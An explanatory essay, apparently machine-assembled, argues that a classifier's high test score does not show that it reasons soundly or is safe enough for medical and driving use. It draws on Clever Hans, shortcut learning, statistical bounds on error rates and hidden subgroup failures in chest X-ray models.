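# Does High Test Accuracy Justify Trusting a Classifier's Reasoning in Safety-Critical Use?

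## The argument from a test score to trust

A classifier is a program that assigns an input, such as an image, to one of a fixed set of classes. A hospital might use one to sort chest X-rays into "pneumonia" and "no pneumonia", and a self-driving car might use one to decide whether a shape in a camera image is a pedestrian. These uses are safety-critical because a wrong output can injure or kill somebody. The usual evidence in a classifier's favour is a test score, which summarises how often it was right on examples it was not trained on. A high score is valuable, but it is less clear what a doctor or a regulator can conclude from it, because showing that a program will usually be right takes different evidence from showing that it decides for good reasons.

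### Training, testing and the basic metrics

Most image classifiers today are neural networks, which are mathematical functions with very many adjustable parameters. Such a network learns to tell a diseased lung from a healthy one from examples, rather than following a rule that someone wrote down. Developers collect the examples, label each with its correct class, and divide them into a training set and a test set. The training procedure compares the network's output on each training example with the label and adjusts the parameters slightly to reduce the error. After many rounds, the developers freeze the parameters and run the classifier on the test set. They keep the two sets apart because a large network can memorise its training examples, so its score on those would show little about its performance on new ones.

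Suppose a test set holds 1,000 X-rays, 100 of them from patients with pneumonia, and the classifier produces these (invented) counts:

| | Output: pneumonia | Output: no pneumonia | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patient has pneumonia | 90 | 10 | 100 |
| Patient does not | 45 | 855 | 900 |

Accuracy is the share of all cases the classifier got right, here (90 + 855) / 1,000, or 94.5%. Sensitivity is the share of ill patients it correctly identified, 90 / 100, or 90%. Specificity is the share of healthy patients it correctly identified, 855 / 900, or 95%. When a disease is uncommon, accuracy alone can make a useless program look good. A program that labeled every X-ray in this set "no pneumonia" would be 90% accurate with a sensitivity of zero.

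The network gives each X-ray a score, and all of these figures depend on the threshold the developers choose for counting a score as "pneumonia". Lowering the threshold catches some of the ten missed patients but causes more false alarms. The area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUC) does not depend on that choice, because the curve plots sensitivity against the rate of false alarms at every threshold. AUC equals the probability that the classifier scores a random positive case above a random negative one, with ties counting half. The test set above contains 100 × 900 = 90,000 pairs of one ill and one healthy patient, and AUC is the fraction that the classifier ranks correctly. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is a perfect ranking.

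### Reasoning in a program that returns only a label

A radiologist who suspects pneumonia can explain why by pointing to a shadow on the film, but the classifier returns only a label and a number. If the word "reasoning" applies to the classifier at all, it refers to its decision strategy, meaning which input features affect the output and how the classifier combines them. The classifier has such a strategy whether or not anyone has identified it. If covering the lungs leaves the output unchanged but covering a corner of the film reverses it, the strategy involves that corner.

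Whether a classifier's strategy is sound depends on its purpose, which people have to supply. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024), a survey of the field, starts from the features relevant to solving the task in the intended way. Its running example is a classifier that sorts photographs of birds into waterbirds and landbirds. The intended cues are the bird's own characteristics, but waterbirds mostly appear in front of water, so a network can score well by using the background. The survey notes that relevance depends on the task. If the goal were to sort the birds by habitat, the background would be the proper cue and the bird's features would be irrelevant.

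The survey calls every correlation between an irrelevant feature and the label spurious, even one that holds throughout nature. A narrower definition is more helpful for deciding whether to trust a classifier. Under it, a correlation is spurious if it holds in the data but not in the conditions of use, and a shortcut is a strategy that relies on such a correlation. A strategy that uses the wrong cue is then not a shortcut if the cue persists in use, and it can keep giving right answers.

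"Reason" has other senses. *Explaining Neural Networks with Reasons* (2025) treats each unit inside a network as a reason and represents it by a list of its activations across all the situations in which the network can operate. This definition is precise, but a reason of this kind could track a pond as easily as a beak. Large reasoning models, which are language models that write out steps before they answer, offer something closer to the radiologist's reasons. Even for these models, accuracy is poor evidence that the answers follow from the written steps. *RFEval* (2026) tested whether they do by giving models reasoning that argued for a wrong answer. After adjustment for differences between models and tasks, the correlation between accuracy and faithfulness to the reasoning was 0.09 (95% interval −0.14 to 0.31), statistically indistinguishable from zero.

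### The horse that could do sums

The standard example of right answers from the wrong cue is Hans, a horse in Berlin in the early 1900s. His owner, a former mathematics teacher named Wilhelm von Osten, spent four years teaching him much as he would have taught a schoolchild. Hans answered by tapping a forefoot, and he appeared to add, work with fractions, spell, read the calendar and name musical notes. He also answered strangers correctly when von Osten was away, which seemed to rule out a trick. On 12 September 1904 thirteen men, including a circus manager, the director of the zoo and the psychologist Carl Stumpf, signed a statement that they had found no intentional signals and that unintentional signals of the familiar kinds were also out of the question. Stumpf later complained that much of the public took the statement to mean that Hans could think, which it did not say.

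Stumpf's co-worker Oskar Pfungst then ran controlled trials, which *Clever Hans* (Pfungst, 1911) describes in detail. He varied one condition at a time, starting with whether the questioner knew the answer. When Hans had to tap a number printed on a card, he was right in 98% of 42 trials in which the questioner had seen the card and in 8% of 49 trials in which nobody had. For addition, von Osten whispered one number into the horse's ear and Pfungst whispered another, so that only Hans could know the sum. Hans got 3 of 31 right. When Pfungst repeated the problems with questioners who knew the answers, Hans got 29 of 31.

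Hans was therefore getting help from somebody, and Pfungst next tried to find out how. He fitted the horse with large blinders. Hans answered 89% correctly in the 56 trials in which he could still see the questioner, and 6% in the 35 in which he certainly could not. Pfungst eventually saw the cue. After posing a problem, the questioner leaned forward very slightly to watch the hoof, and Hans began to tap. At the expected number, the questioner's head jerked up very slightly, and Hans stopped.

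To test whether the movement controlled the answer, Pfungst made it on purpose. He asked Hans for the sum of 3 and 4 but stayed bent forward until the fourteenth tap, and Hans tapped 14 times. Pfungst then took the horse's place in the laboratory, tapping while 25 people in turn concentrated on a number. None of the 25 knew what he was looking for, and all but two made the same kind of involuntary movement.

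Von Osten seems to have been honest. He had rewarded correct answers with carrots and bread, and Hans could earn them by watching the questioner. Hans's 98% was a good measure of how often he would be right when he could see someone who knew the answer, but it didn't show whether he could read a number. Writers on machine learning now call it the "Clever Hans effect" when a system gets right answers from cues unrelated to its task.

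### Five premises

People who move from a high test score to trust in a classifier seldom spell out the steps. Written out, the argument needs five premises:

1. The score closely estimates the classifier's error rate under test conditions, and that rate is low enough.
2. The errors that the score counts are the errors that matter.
3. The conditions of use resemble the test.
4. A classifier that scores this well must be using sound cues.
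5. Reliability and sound cues together suffice for trust.

Premises 1 to 3 lead to the conclusion that people can rely on the outputs, but each can fail independently of the others. A test set may be too small to estimate a low error rate precisely, or the developers may have tuned the classifier to it. Accuracy counts each of the ten missed patients in the table above the same as each of the 45 false alarms, although an untreated pneumonia may do far more harm than an unnecessary second look. The X-rays in a new hospital may also differ from those in the test. *Model Science* (2025), a proposal for how to evaluate AI systems, classes a score from an ordinary train-test split as performance on "optimistic" data, one level below performance on "realistic" data.

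Two accounts of testing arrive at nearly the same list. *Formalizing Trust in Artificial Intelligence* (2020) names three assumptions behind any use of data to validate a model: the data accurately represent their source, the source does not shift appreciably over time, and the metric captures what users are counting on. Freiesleben and Zezulka (2025), in *The Benchmarking Epistemology*, treat a test score as a measurement, M, from which a conclusion, I, follows only with the help of additional assumptions, A:

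M ∧ A → I

The broader the conclusion, the more A must include. Inferring the error rate on fresh cases of the same kind requires enough test data, independent of the model and drawn independently from a single distribution. Inferring performance on other data requires evidence that the model is robust across related problems and distributions. Inferring that anyone should act on the outputs requires a decision rule that reflects the value of the outcomes, treats subgroups fairly and has no bad effects on the wider system. Freiesleben and Zezulka compare these steps to the spans of a bridge, an analogy they borrow from the educational measurement theorist Michael Kane. If one step fails, the whole inference can fail even if the others hold.

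None of these conditions concerns which features the model used, and only premise 4 is about the model's reasoning. The conditions could all hold for a classifier that identifies birds by their backgrounds, as long as the backgrounds it meets in use keep matching the birds.

Premise 4 rests on the idea that nothing else could explain such a good score, but a network can also score well by relying on misleading cues. Able people thought the same about Hans. Stumpf recalled that many details of the horse's performance seemed to have no explanation other than real understanding. Training supplies inputs and labels but doesn't specify how the network should get from one to the other. The test set usually comes from the same collection as the training set, so a misleading cue in one tends to be present in the other, as *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning,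 Clever Hans* (2026) points out. Average accuracy then stays high through every stage of model selection. In *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020) define shortcuts partly by their good performance on standard benchmarks.

A defender could claim only that a classifier with a high score probably relies on sound cues. How probable this is depends on the test cases. If relying on the likely unsound cues would give wrong answers in some cases, as it did in Pfungst's trials with the horse Clever Hans, success on those cases is evidence about which cues the classifier uses. Even a thousand more trials in which the questioner knew the answer and stood in full view would not have shown whether Hans was calculating or reacting to the questioner.

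### Reliable outputs and sound strategies come apart

The bird classifier can illustrate all four combinations:

| | Reliable outputs in use | Unreliable outputs in use |
|---|---|---|
| **Sound strategy** | It judges by bill and feet, and users send sharp photographs | It judges by bill and feet, and users send photographs too dark to show them |
| **Unsound strategy** | It judges by background, and users photograph ducks on ponds and pheasants in fields | It judges by background, and users photograph ducks in farmyards |

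In either row, different photographs are enough to move a classifier from the left column to the right, with no change to the program. Reliability therefore depends on the conditions of use as well as the classifier, while soundness stays the same as long as the program and the task do. A test score cannot establish that a strategy is sound, because both strategies could score equally high on sharp photographs of birds in their usual habitats. The upper right-hand cell shows that soundness is not enough either. A classifier that uses the proper features can still misdiagnose a patient from a poor image, and its sound method does not help that patient.

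Some real classifiers belong in the lower row. *All I Hear is Noise* (2026), a study of clinical speech data, cites a model that identified Alzheimer's disease in one collection of recordings with nearly 100% accuracy from the silent segments alone. The model was not using what the patients said, and someone who knew only its score would have had no reason to suspect this.

### Reliance and trust

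Premise 5 uses the word "trust", which most philosophers take to mean relying on someone plus something more, though they disagree about what the addition is. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Trust* entry, the owner of an alarm clock relies on it and may be disappointed when it breaks, but the clock has not betrayed anyone. Hatherley (2020), in *Limits of trust in medical AI*, contrasts a burglar who relies on a homeowner to leave at nine every Monday with a patient who trusts his doctor of fifteen years. Hatherley argues that a patient can rely on an AI system but cannot trust it, because it has neither goodwill nor obligations. Some philosophers accordingly regard talk of trusting artefacts as a category mistake, as *Healthy Distrust in AI systems* (2025) records. Simion and Kelp disagree, arguing that artefacts have functions, that functions bring norms, and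 that an artefact disposed to meet those norms can be trustworthy. *Honesty and Its Limits* (2026) discusses their proposal without accepting that a tool can have obligations. The argument from a test score needs only the less demanding definition in *Formalizing Trust in Artificial Intelligence*, on which a person trusts a model if they believe it capable of some stated performance and accept the risk that it will fail. That trust is warranted if the model's capability causes it.

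Even on this thinner notion, warranted trust can have two sources. *Formalizing Trust in Artificial Intelligence* compares them to trusting one doctor for her long history of correct diagnoses and another for citing respectable studies in support of her claims. The history corresponds to premises 1 to 3 and the studies to premise 4. Premise 5 requires both, which may be more than trust needs. A reliabilist, who holds that a reliable process justifies a belief whether or not anyone can explain the process, would accept the first doctor's record alone.

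## What a test score measures and how much a safety-critical use demands

Premise 1 of the argument from a test score to trust combines two claims. The first is that the score gives a close estimate of the classifier's real error rate under test conditions, and the second is that this rate is low enough. A large and fair test can establish the first claim. But some safety-critical uses require errors to be so rare that no test can establish the second in advance.

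### What an error-free test shows

The best possible result is a test with no errors at all. Even then the error rate need not be zero, since a classifier that errs once in 10,000 cases will get through 1,000 cases without a mistake about nine times in ten. To find how high the rate could still be, let p be the error rate and n the number of independent test cases. The probability of n correct answers in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which that probability falls to 5%:

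(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms of both sides gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p, so

p ≈ 3 / n

Statisticians call this the rule of three. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) urged surgeons to remember it whenever they read that an operation has had no complications so far.

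By the rule of three, n error-free test cases give a 95% upper bound on the error rate of about 3/n. So 3,000 error-free cases bound the rate only at 0.1%, and a bound of one in a million needs about 3 million. A single error raises the bound to about 4.7/n, or 0.16% for 3,000 cases. The 95% means that a classifier with a true error rate above the 3/n bound would get a perfect score less than 5% of the time; it is not the probability that the classifier is safe.

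The n in the formula counts only the cases in which the error could occur. The invented pneumonia test in the previous section had 1,000 X-rays, but only 100 came from patients with pneumonia. If the classifier had caught all 100, the bound on its miss rate would still be 3%. It actually missed ten, which is compatible with a true miss rate from about 5% to 18%. The cases must also be independent. Ten X-rays of one patient, or ten consecutive frames from a car's camera, are so similar that they may provide little more evidence than one.

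### How low the rate has to be

Civil aviation has long required some equipment to have fewer than one catastrophic failure per billion (10⁹) hours of operation. Even at that rate, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft would have about a 10% chance of at least one such failure in 30 years (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993, *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*). An airliner also carries many systems that could fail in this way.

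Testing cannot confirm a failure rate as low as one in a billion ten-hour missions. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli (1993), working at NASA, calculated how long such a test would take. A system with that failure rate has a mean time to failure of about 10¹⁰ hours, so the expected time to run one copy until it failed is 1.14 million years. Running 10,000 copies at once would still take 114 years, on average, to produce a first failure.

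A limit on failures per hour allows far fewer failures per decision when the system makes many decisions an hour. At ten inputs a second, Butler and Finelli's system may fail on no more than about 3 inputs in 10¹⁵. An image classifier that is right on 99.9% of camera frames makes an error every 100 seconds on average at the same rate. A car can avoid crashing despite such errors if it combines many frames and several sensors before it acts. The classifier's accuracy per image is therefore a poor guide to how often the car will crash.

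Butler and Finelli allow an exception for slow systems that engineers can test quickly. If a system makes one decision a day and each trial takes a tenth of a second, the expected test time drops to 1.3 years. A program that reads X-rays can likewise run through stored images much faster than patients arrive, but somebody also has to determine whether each answer was right. That takes an expert reading or a record of what later happened to the patient, so three million trustworthy labels are much harder to obtain than three million runs of the program.

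Littlewood and Strigini reached the same conclusion by a different route. They took a Bayesian approach, in which an assessor starts with a degree of belief about the failure rate and updates it on the evidence. For an assessor who starts with no relevant knowledge and then sees t₀ hours of operation without failure, the probability of at least t more hours without failure is

t₀ / (t₀ + t)

When t equals t₀, the probability is one half, so a system that has run for 1,000 hours without failure has an even chance of running for another 1,000. An even chance of a billion hours without failure requires first testing the system for a billion hours without failure. Fixing faults as they appear has diminishing returns, because the frequent faults show up first and the rare ones remain. Between the 40th and 130th failures in one set of test data that Littlewood and Strigini analyse, total testing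 time grew almost twelvefold, while the estimated mean time to the next failure grew less than fourfold.

The alternative is to start with strong beliefs, which need their own basis, usually a good development method. But if a method has succeeded in all of its n previous uses, and nothing else is known about it, the expected chance that it succeeds next time is (n + 1)/(n + 2). After ten successes in ten uses, that chance is about 92%, far below the near-certainty required.

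Readers have often credited Littlewood and Strigini with setting a fixed numerical limit on what testing can show. In *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (2011), a look back after twenty years, they deny having set one. The limit varies with the system and the money available for testing. Cheap computing had by then made very long simulated tests possible, but they thought this shifted the doubt to whether the simulation and the program that marks its answers were correct.

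Testing can still be enough where the requirement is modest. Littlewood and Strigini give the example of robotic surgery, where humans fail often enough that a moderately dependable robot could reduce the risk. Similarly, if doctors miss one case in ten in a diagnostic task, a test with a few hundred ill patients can show whether a classifier misses only half as many. The same test set may be far too small for a classifier used in an aircraft.

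### How many miles a driverless car would need

Driving lies between these two. Human drivers kill tens of thousands of Americans a year, but they drive so far that deaths per mile are rare. *Driving to Safety* (Kalra and Paddock, 2016), a study for the research institute RAND, uses the 2013 American rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. Its first result follows from the rule of three. Self-driving cars would have to travel about 275 million miles (3 divided by 1.09 × 10⁻⁸) without a death to show with 95% confidence that they are no deadlier than human drivers. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would need about 12.5 years to cover that distance.

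That is the most favourable case, because a real fleet will have some fatal crashes. Estimating its death rate to within 20% requires about 96 deaths, or (1.96 / 0.2)². At the human death rate, that takes 8.8 billion miles of driving. Showing that the car is 20% better than human drivers takes even more. The table gives Kalra and Paddock's results for deaths and for more common events.

| What the miles must show, with 95% confidence | Deaths (1.09 per 100 million miles) | Reported injuries (77) | Reported crashes (190) |
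|---|---|---|---|
| Rate no higher than the human one, if no failure occurs | 275 million | 3.9 million | 1.6 million |
| Rate to within 20% | 8.8 billion | 125 million | 51 million |
| Rate 20% below the human one (with an 80% chance of detecting this) | 11 billion | 161 million | 65 million |

The human benchmark has changed only slightly since then. *Risk Assessment of Autonomous Driving* (2026) puts it at about 1.1 to 1.4 per 100 million miles since 2014, which would lower the 275 million to between 210 and 270 million.

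In an exchange on a system-safety mailing list, Derek Jones objected that a fleet of 100 cars is far too small. He called the 400 years it would need to drive 8.8 billion miles "just silly", and calculated that 100,000 cars driving an hour a day could cover the distance in 14 years. Strigini (2025), in *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, replied that Kalra and Paddock were asking how to show that a car is safe enough before anyone permits its mass use. Data from a large fleet would instead show whether a car already in mass use has been safe. Waymo's cars, for instance, have now covered more than 270 million miles without a driver, but largely after regulators had let them onto public roads. People who ride in or walk near the early cars bear the risk while the evidence accumulates.

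Another reply is to count something more frequent than deaths. Bishop (2016), in *How Many Miles of Driving Would It Take*, suggested counting crashes. He read from RAND's graph that this would require about a million miles, or 100 cars driving 10,000 miles each. He reasoned that driverless cars will still have the seat belts and airbags that keep most crashes from killing anyone. This works if a driverless car's crashes are about as deadly as a human driver's. A car that had fewer minor crashes but sometimes failed to detect a pedestrian while driving fast would look safer on this measure than it was.

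Near misses are more frequent still. *How good are deep learning methods for automated road safety analysis* (2025) lists their advantages as quicker and cheaper data collection and richer data. A common measure is time to collision, the time until two road users would hit each other if neither changed course. But crash risk is hard to infer from near misses. *Simulating the Unseen* (2025) notes that many encounters with less than 1.5 seconds to collision end safely, and that the relation between near misses and crashes changes with the setting and the chosen threshold. It concludes that such measures can rank situations by severity but cannot be relied on for the absolute risk, which premise 1 needs.

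The most developed reply brings in what engineers know before the road test begins. Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, use a cautious form of Bayesian inference. The assessor states only a limited belief, namely a confidence θ that the car already meets an ambitious target rate ε. The method then searches all the complete sets of beliefs that fit this statement for the one least favourable to the car. After n miles without a death, the confidence that the true rate is no higher than p is at least

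θ(1 − ε)ⁿ / [θ(1 − ε)ⁿ + (1 − θ)(1 − p)ⁿ]

The least favourable beliefs put all the remaining doubt, 1 − θ, on a death rate just above p, because a record without deaths does least to rule out that rate. An assessor who starts out 90% confident that a vehicle meets a target 100 times safer than human drivers needs 69 million miles without a death, a quarter of RAND's figure, to claim that it is as safe as human drivers. An assessor who starts out only 10% confident needs 476 million.

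The saving thus comes entirely from θ, and somebody has to justify the 90%. Zhao and colleagues suggest that it could rest on a simple safety subsystem, such as one that stops the car, which engineers can verify by conventional means because it does not depend on machine learning. The method is also stricter than RAND's once deaths occur. After 43 deaths, it requires about 79 billion miles, while RAND's requires 5 billion. Manufacturers revise the software constantly, and updates require more miles too. If the company is 99% sure that a new version is no worse than one that has driven its 69 million miles without a death, the new version needs another 19 million. If the company is 80% sure, the new version needs 170 million.

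### What inflates a score

All of these calculations assume a fair test. In practice a score can come out too high even when nobody has cheated.

The most common reason is leakage, in which information about the test cases gets into training. Medical collections are prone to it because many patients have had more than one X-ray. ChestX-ray14, a public collection used in much of the research on chest X-ray classifiers, holds 112,120 X-rays from 30,805 patients (Oakden-Rayner, Carneiro and colleagues, 2019, *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging*). If developers divide such a collection at random by X-ray, many patients will have one X-ray in the training set and another in the test set. A network can then get the second X-ray right by recognising the patient's ribs or pacemaker. Dividing by patient prevents this. In driving, neighbouring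 frames of one video create the same problem, which developers can avoid by keeping each journey in a single set. Leakage can also be indirect, as when developers use the full collection to choose the classifier's input features before setting the test cases aside.

Choosing among classifiers by their scores on the same test set tends to inflate the winner's score. Suppose a team builds 100 versions of a classifier, each of which would be right 90% of the time on new cases, and tests them all on the same 1,000 cases. Chance alone spreads the scores around 90% with a standard deviation of about 0.95 percentage points. If the versions err independently, the best of the 100 will score about 92.4%, and the team will report that version. Real versions make many of the same mistakes, which shrinks the effect, but public test sets may go through thousands of such comparisons over the years. The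 rule of three applies to a classifier that its developers fixed before the test, so a team that picks the winner afterwards needs new cases to measure its accuracy.

Wrong labels can lower or raise a test score. If 2% of the labels in a test set are wrong at random, a perfect classifier scores 98%, so the test cannot confirm an error rate of one in a thousand. Systematic errors are the dangerous ones. Oakden-Rayner and colleagues examined MURA, a collection of bone and joint X-rays labelled "normal" or "abnormal". When a radiologist reviewed the films, only 60% of those with degenerative joint disease had originally been labelled abnormal. A classifier trained on such labels learns to call many diseased joints normal, and those answers count as correct because the test set has the same fault.

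### Which errors the score counts

Even an accurate error rate can mislead if it mixes errors with very different consequences, which is the concern of premise 2. Salako and Muhammad (2026) show in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* that mixing them can also undermine premise 1. They consider a monitor in a self-driving car that either allows a planned manoeuvre or intervenes. An assessor starts out 90% confident that the monitor meets a strict accuracy target. After a long run of correct decisions, the monitor fails once. If the log records only "one failure", a finite number of further successes restores the assessor's confidence.

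Now suppose the log records that the failure was a false alarm. A sceptic can argue that a sufficiently accurate monitor might err only by missing dangers, in which case this failure shows that the monitor is not accurate enough. Without separate evidence about how often accurate monitors make each kind of error, the assessor cannot rule this out. The confidence the assessor can defend then falls to zero, and no number of later successes restores it. An assessor who had only a combined count of both kinds of error would have accepted the monitor again, believing the calculation was cautious. However, sorting the errors takes work, because a safe outcome after the monitor brakes the car does not show that the braking was necessary. Engineers have to reconstruct what would have happened without it.

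In medicine, the balance between false alarms and misses depends heavily on prevalence, the share of people tested who have the disease. Take a screening program for a disease that affects 1% of those screened, and a classifier with a sensitivity and a specificity of 95%. Out of 10,000 people:

| | Alarm | No alarm | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ill | 95 | 5 | 100 |
| Healthy | 495 | 9,405 | 9,900 |
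| Total | 590 | 9,410 | 10,000 |

Only 95 of the 590 alarms are true, or 16%. This share is the positive predictive value, and in general it equals

(sensitivity × prevalence) / [sensitivity × prevalence + (1 − specificity) × (1 − prevalence)]

If half the people tested were ill, as in many test sets that developers have balanced, the same formula would give 95%. The classifier and its AUC would be the same in both cases, because AUC compares ill people with healthy ones regardless of how many there are of each. A doctor who knows only that the classifier "is 95% accurate" is likely to believe a positive result, even though five out of six are wrong. Negative results deserve far more confidence, since only 5 of the 9,410 are wrong.

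A program that always answers "healthy" would be more accurate than this classifier, 99% to 95%, but all its errors would be misses. If a false alarm does one unit of harm and a miss does r units, the classifier's errors do 5r + 495 units of harm and the program's do 100r, so the classifier is the better choice once r exceeds about 5.2. For a cancer that is curable only when found early, r could be in the hundreds.

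The same ratio, r, determines where to set the alarm threshold. Raising the alarm is worthwhile when the probability of disease is greater than 1/(1 + r). If r is 100, the alarm should sound at a probability of about 1%, which means accepting many false alarms. Somebody has to choose r, because it can't be derived from a test score. The choice is even harder in driving, where a false alarm at motorway speed can cause a crash by making the car brake for nothing.

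### Patients hidden in an average

Sensitivity and specificity are themselves averages over patients who may differ in ways that matter. Oakden-Rayner and colleagues looked for such differences in a neural network that detects collapsed lungs (pneumothorax) on the films in ChestX-ray14. Its AUC was 0.87, close to the published result it was meant to reproduce. A radiologist who went through the network's misses noticed that many were patients without a chest drain, the tube that doctors insert to treat the condition. The team then labelled every collapsed lung in the test set as having a drain or not:

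| Patients with a collapsed lung | AUC | Share of alarms that were true |
|---|---|---|
| With a chest drain | 0.94 | 90% |
| Without a chest drain | 0.77 | 60% |

About 80% of the collapsed lungs in the test set had a drain, so the overall figure mostly reflected patients whom doctors had already diagnosed and treated. The network did worst on untreated patients, who would benefit most from a warning because an untreated collapsed lung can kill. *Slicing Through Bias* (2024) later found that classifiers give higher scores to X-rays with a drain, whether or not the lung has collapsed, which is strong evidence that the drain itself affects the output.

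A classifier can also do poorly on a hidden subgroup without relying on a misleading cue. Oakden-Rayner and colleagues also examined a hip-fracture classifier with an AUC of 0.994, where 1 is perfect. It caught 98.1% of fractures overall but only 90% of the subtle ones, which a tired doctor is most likely to overlook. The test included only 38 subtle fractures, and the classifier missed about four, so its true miss rate on them could be anywhere from roughly 3% to 25%. This is the same small-sample problem as before, and each further division of the test set makes it worse.

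The usual summary of such results is worst-group accuracy, the lowest accuracy on any one group of test cases. If a classifier is 99% accurate on a group containing 95% of patients and 40% accurate on the other 5%, its average accuracy is 96% and its worst-group accuracy is 40%. High worst-group accuracy supports premise 2 better than a high average does, provided that the groups are the right ones and each is large enough to measure.

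Recent models still fail this kind of check. Kale and Bajwa (2026), in *Aggregate Accuracy Hides Diagnosis-Specific Failure in Medical Vision-Language Models*, tested five openly available models that answer in text on 6,048 yes-or-no questions about chest X-rays, balanced by sex, age band, finding and correct answer. Two of the models, HuatuoGPT-Vision and Qwen2.5-VL, detected none of the 432 collapsed lungs. By the rule of three, zero detections in 432 cases implies a sensitivity of no more than about 0.7%. Both models failed again on a second collection, in which radiologists had outlined each collapsed lung by hand, and they missed even the largest.

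These two models averaged 53% and 52% accuracy, barely above the 50% that guessing would score. MedGemma, the most accurate of the five at 70%, better illustrates what an average can hide. It found 95% of the cases of atelectasis, a partial collapse of lung tissue, but also reported atelectasis in 68% of the films without it, and it detected only 38% of the collapsed lungs. The models' confidence did not reveal their errors either. Qwen2.5-VL was on average 97.6% confident in its answers about collapsed lungs, half of which were wrong.

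Kale and Bajwa could check these groups because the collection records each patient's age and sex and the findings on each film. Chest drains were not among the recorded findings until a radiologist added them. *Revealing Hidden Failure Modes in Chest X-ray Classification via Spectral Domain Analysis* (2026) argues more generally that sorting patients by recorded attributes misses failures that depend on unrecorded properties of the image itself. Even a recorded group can be too small to test. Kale and Bajwa had to leave pneumonia out of their comparison because, among more than 112,000 X-rays, they found only five positive films from men over 80.

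## Right answers for the wrong reasons

Researchers have tested premise 4 by looking for unsound strategies behind high scores. They have found such strategies in many image classifiers, including some that scored among the best of their time. Showing that a classifier depends on a particular wrong cue is harder than showing that the cue was available to it.

### What makes a strategy a shortcut

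Geirhos and colleagues use a toy task, telling pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In the training pictures, stars always appeared at the top right or bottom left, and moons at the top left or bottom right. At least three features could therefore separate the two: shape, the number of white pixels (the moons were smaller) and position. A simple neural network learned to use position. It did very well on new pictures with the same layout, but its accuracy fell to chance once position no longer matched shape.

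They define a shortcut as a rule that succeeds on the training data and on new data from the same source, but fails on data that differ systematically from both. The intended solution succeeds on all three. An ordinary test set comes from the same source as the training data, so it cannot distinguish a shortcut from the intended solution. Whether a network can take a particular shortcut also depends on its design. A convolutional network, which applies the same small filters all over a picture, could not have used the shortcut based on position.

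### A marker that beats the disease

Suppose a test set contains images of 1,000 patients, half of them ill. A machine used mostly for ill patients leaves a small marker on its images, so the marker appears on the images of 98% of the ill patients and 2% of the healthy ones. One rule answers "ill" whenever it finds the marker. Another uses signs of the disease itself and is right for 90% of patients in each group. At a second hospital, staff use the machine for 10% of patients, regardless of whether they are ill.

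| | Accuracy, first hospital | Accuracy, second hospital | Sensitivity, second hospital |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rule that reads the marker | 98% | 50% | 10% |
| Rule that reads the disease | 90% | 90% | 90% |

In the first hospital, the marker rule is right about 490 ill patients and 490 healthy ones. In the second, the marker appears on 50 of 500 ill patients and 50 of 500 healthy ones, so the rule gets 50 + 450 = 500 patients right and misses 450 ill patients. A developer who chose between the rules by their scores in the first hospital would choose the wrong one.

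It might seem that a network able to see both cues would combine them and so be partly protected. In this example it would not be. Take a patient whose image shows the marker but no sign of disease. If the two cues err independently, the probability that this patient is ill is

(0.98 × 0.10) / (0.98 × 0.10 + 0.02 × 0.90) ≈ 0.84

The most accurate answer is therefore still "ill". By the same arithmetic, a patient with signs of disease but no marker is probably healthy. The best combination of the two cues classifies every patient according to the marker, and the signs of disease affect only the network's confidence.

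The first hospital's test set contains evidence against the marker rule. Ten ill patients lack the marker and ten healthy ones have it. The marker rule gets all 20 wrong, while the disease rule should get about 18 right. But these patients are only 2% of the test set, so they lower the marker rule's accuracy by only two percentage points. Someone who suspected that the classifier was using the marker could score them separately, but would otherwise have no reason to pick them out.

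Training favours such a cue because it reduces the error. Geirhos and colleagues attribute the problem partly to the data, where certain backgrounds often appear with certain classes, and partly to this way of learning. A network that only has to tell cows from other things can rely on any feature that separates them, without learning everything that makes a cow a cow. Ordinary image networks depend so heavily on surface texture that they classify a picture of a cat with an elephant's skin as an elephant.

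Splitting the data at random preserves the cue. Each ill patient has the same chance of landing in the test set whether or not their image carries the marker, so about 98% of ill patients' images will carry it in both the training and test sets. Collecting ten times as many images from the same hospital would not help, because the marker would be just as common among ill patients.

### In the data, in the model, in the decision

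Finding a marker in the data does not show that a given classifier uses it. Phuntsho, Abdullah and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptation of Foundation Models in Medical Image Analysis*, a review of more than 700 studies, separate claims that people often run together:

| Claim | Evidence that would support it |
|---|---|
| The data contain a spurious correlation | Counts of how often the cue and the label occur together, in the data and in the conditions of use |
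| The model encodes the cue | A second classifier can recover the cue from the numbers the model computes inside itself |
| The model relies on the cue | The output changes when someone alters the cue and leaves the medical content alone, or errors grow when someone breaks the link between cue and label |

Each claim can be true without the one below it. A network may fail to encode a marker that is plainly in the data, or it may encode the marker without the marker affecting the diagnosis.

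Pathology, the study of tissue under the microscope, shows why the difference matters. Hospitals stain and scan tissue differently, so their slides vary in colour and texture. Many pathology classifiers now start from a foundation model, a large network trained on a broad collection of images, which turns each image into a list of numbers called a representation. Developers then train a small classifier on these representations. *Current Pathology Foundation Models are unrobust to Medical Center Differences* (2025) found that every model it tested strongly represented the medical centre a slide came from. Only one model's representations grouped images more by cancer type than by centre. *PANDA-PLUS-Bench* (2025) reports that this evaluation covered ten models and that, for nine of them, a classifier could identify the centre with 93–99% accuracy.

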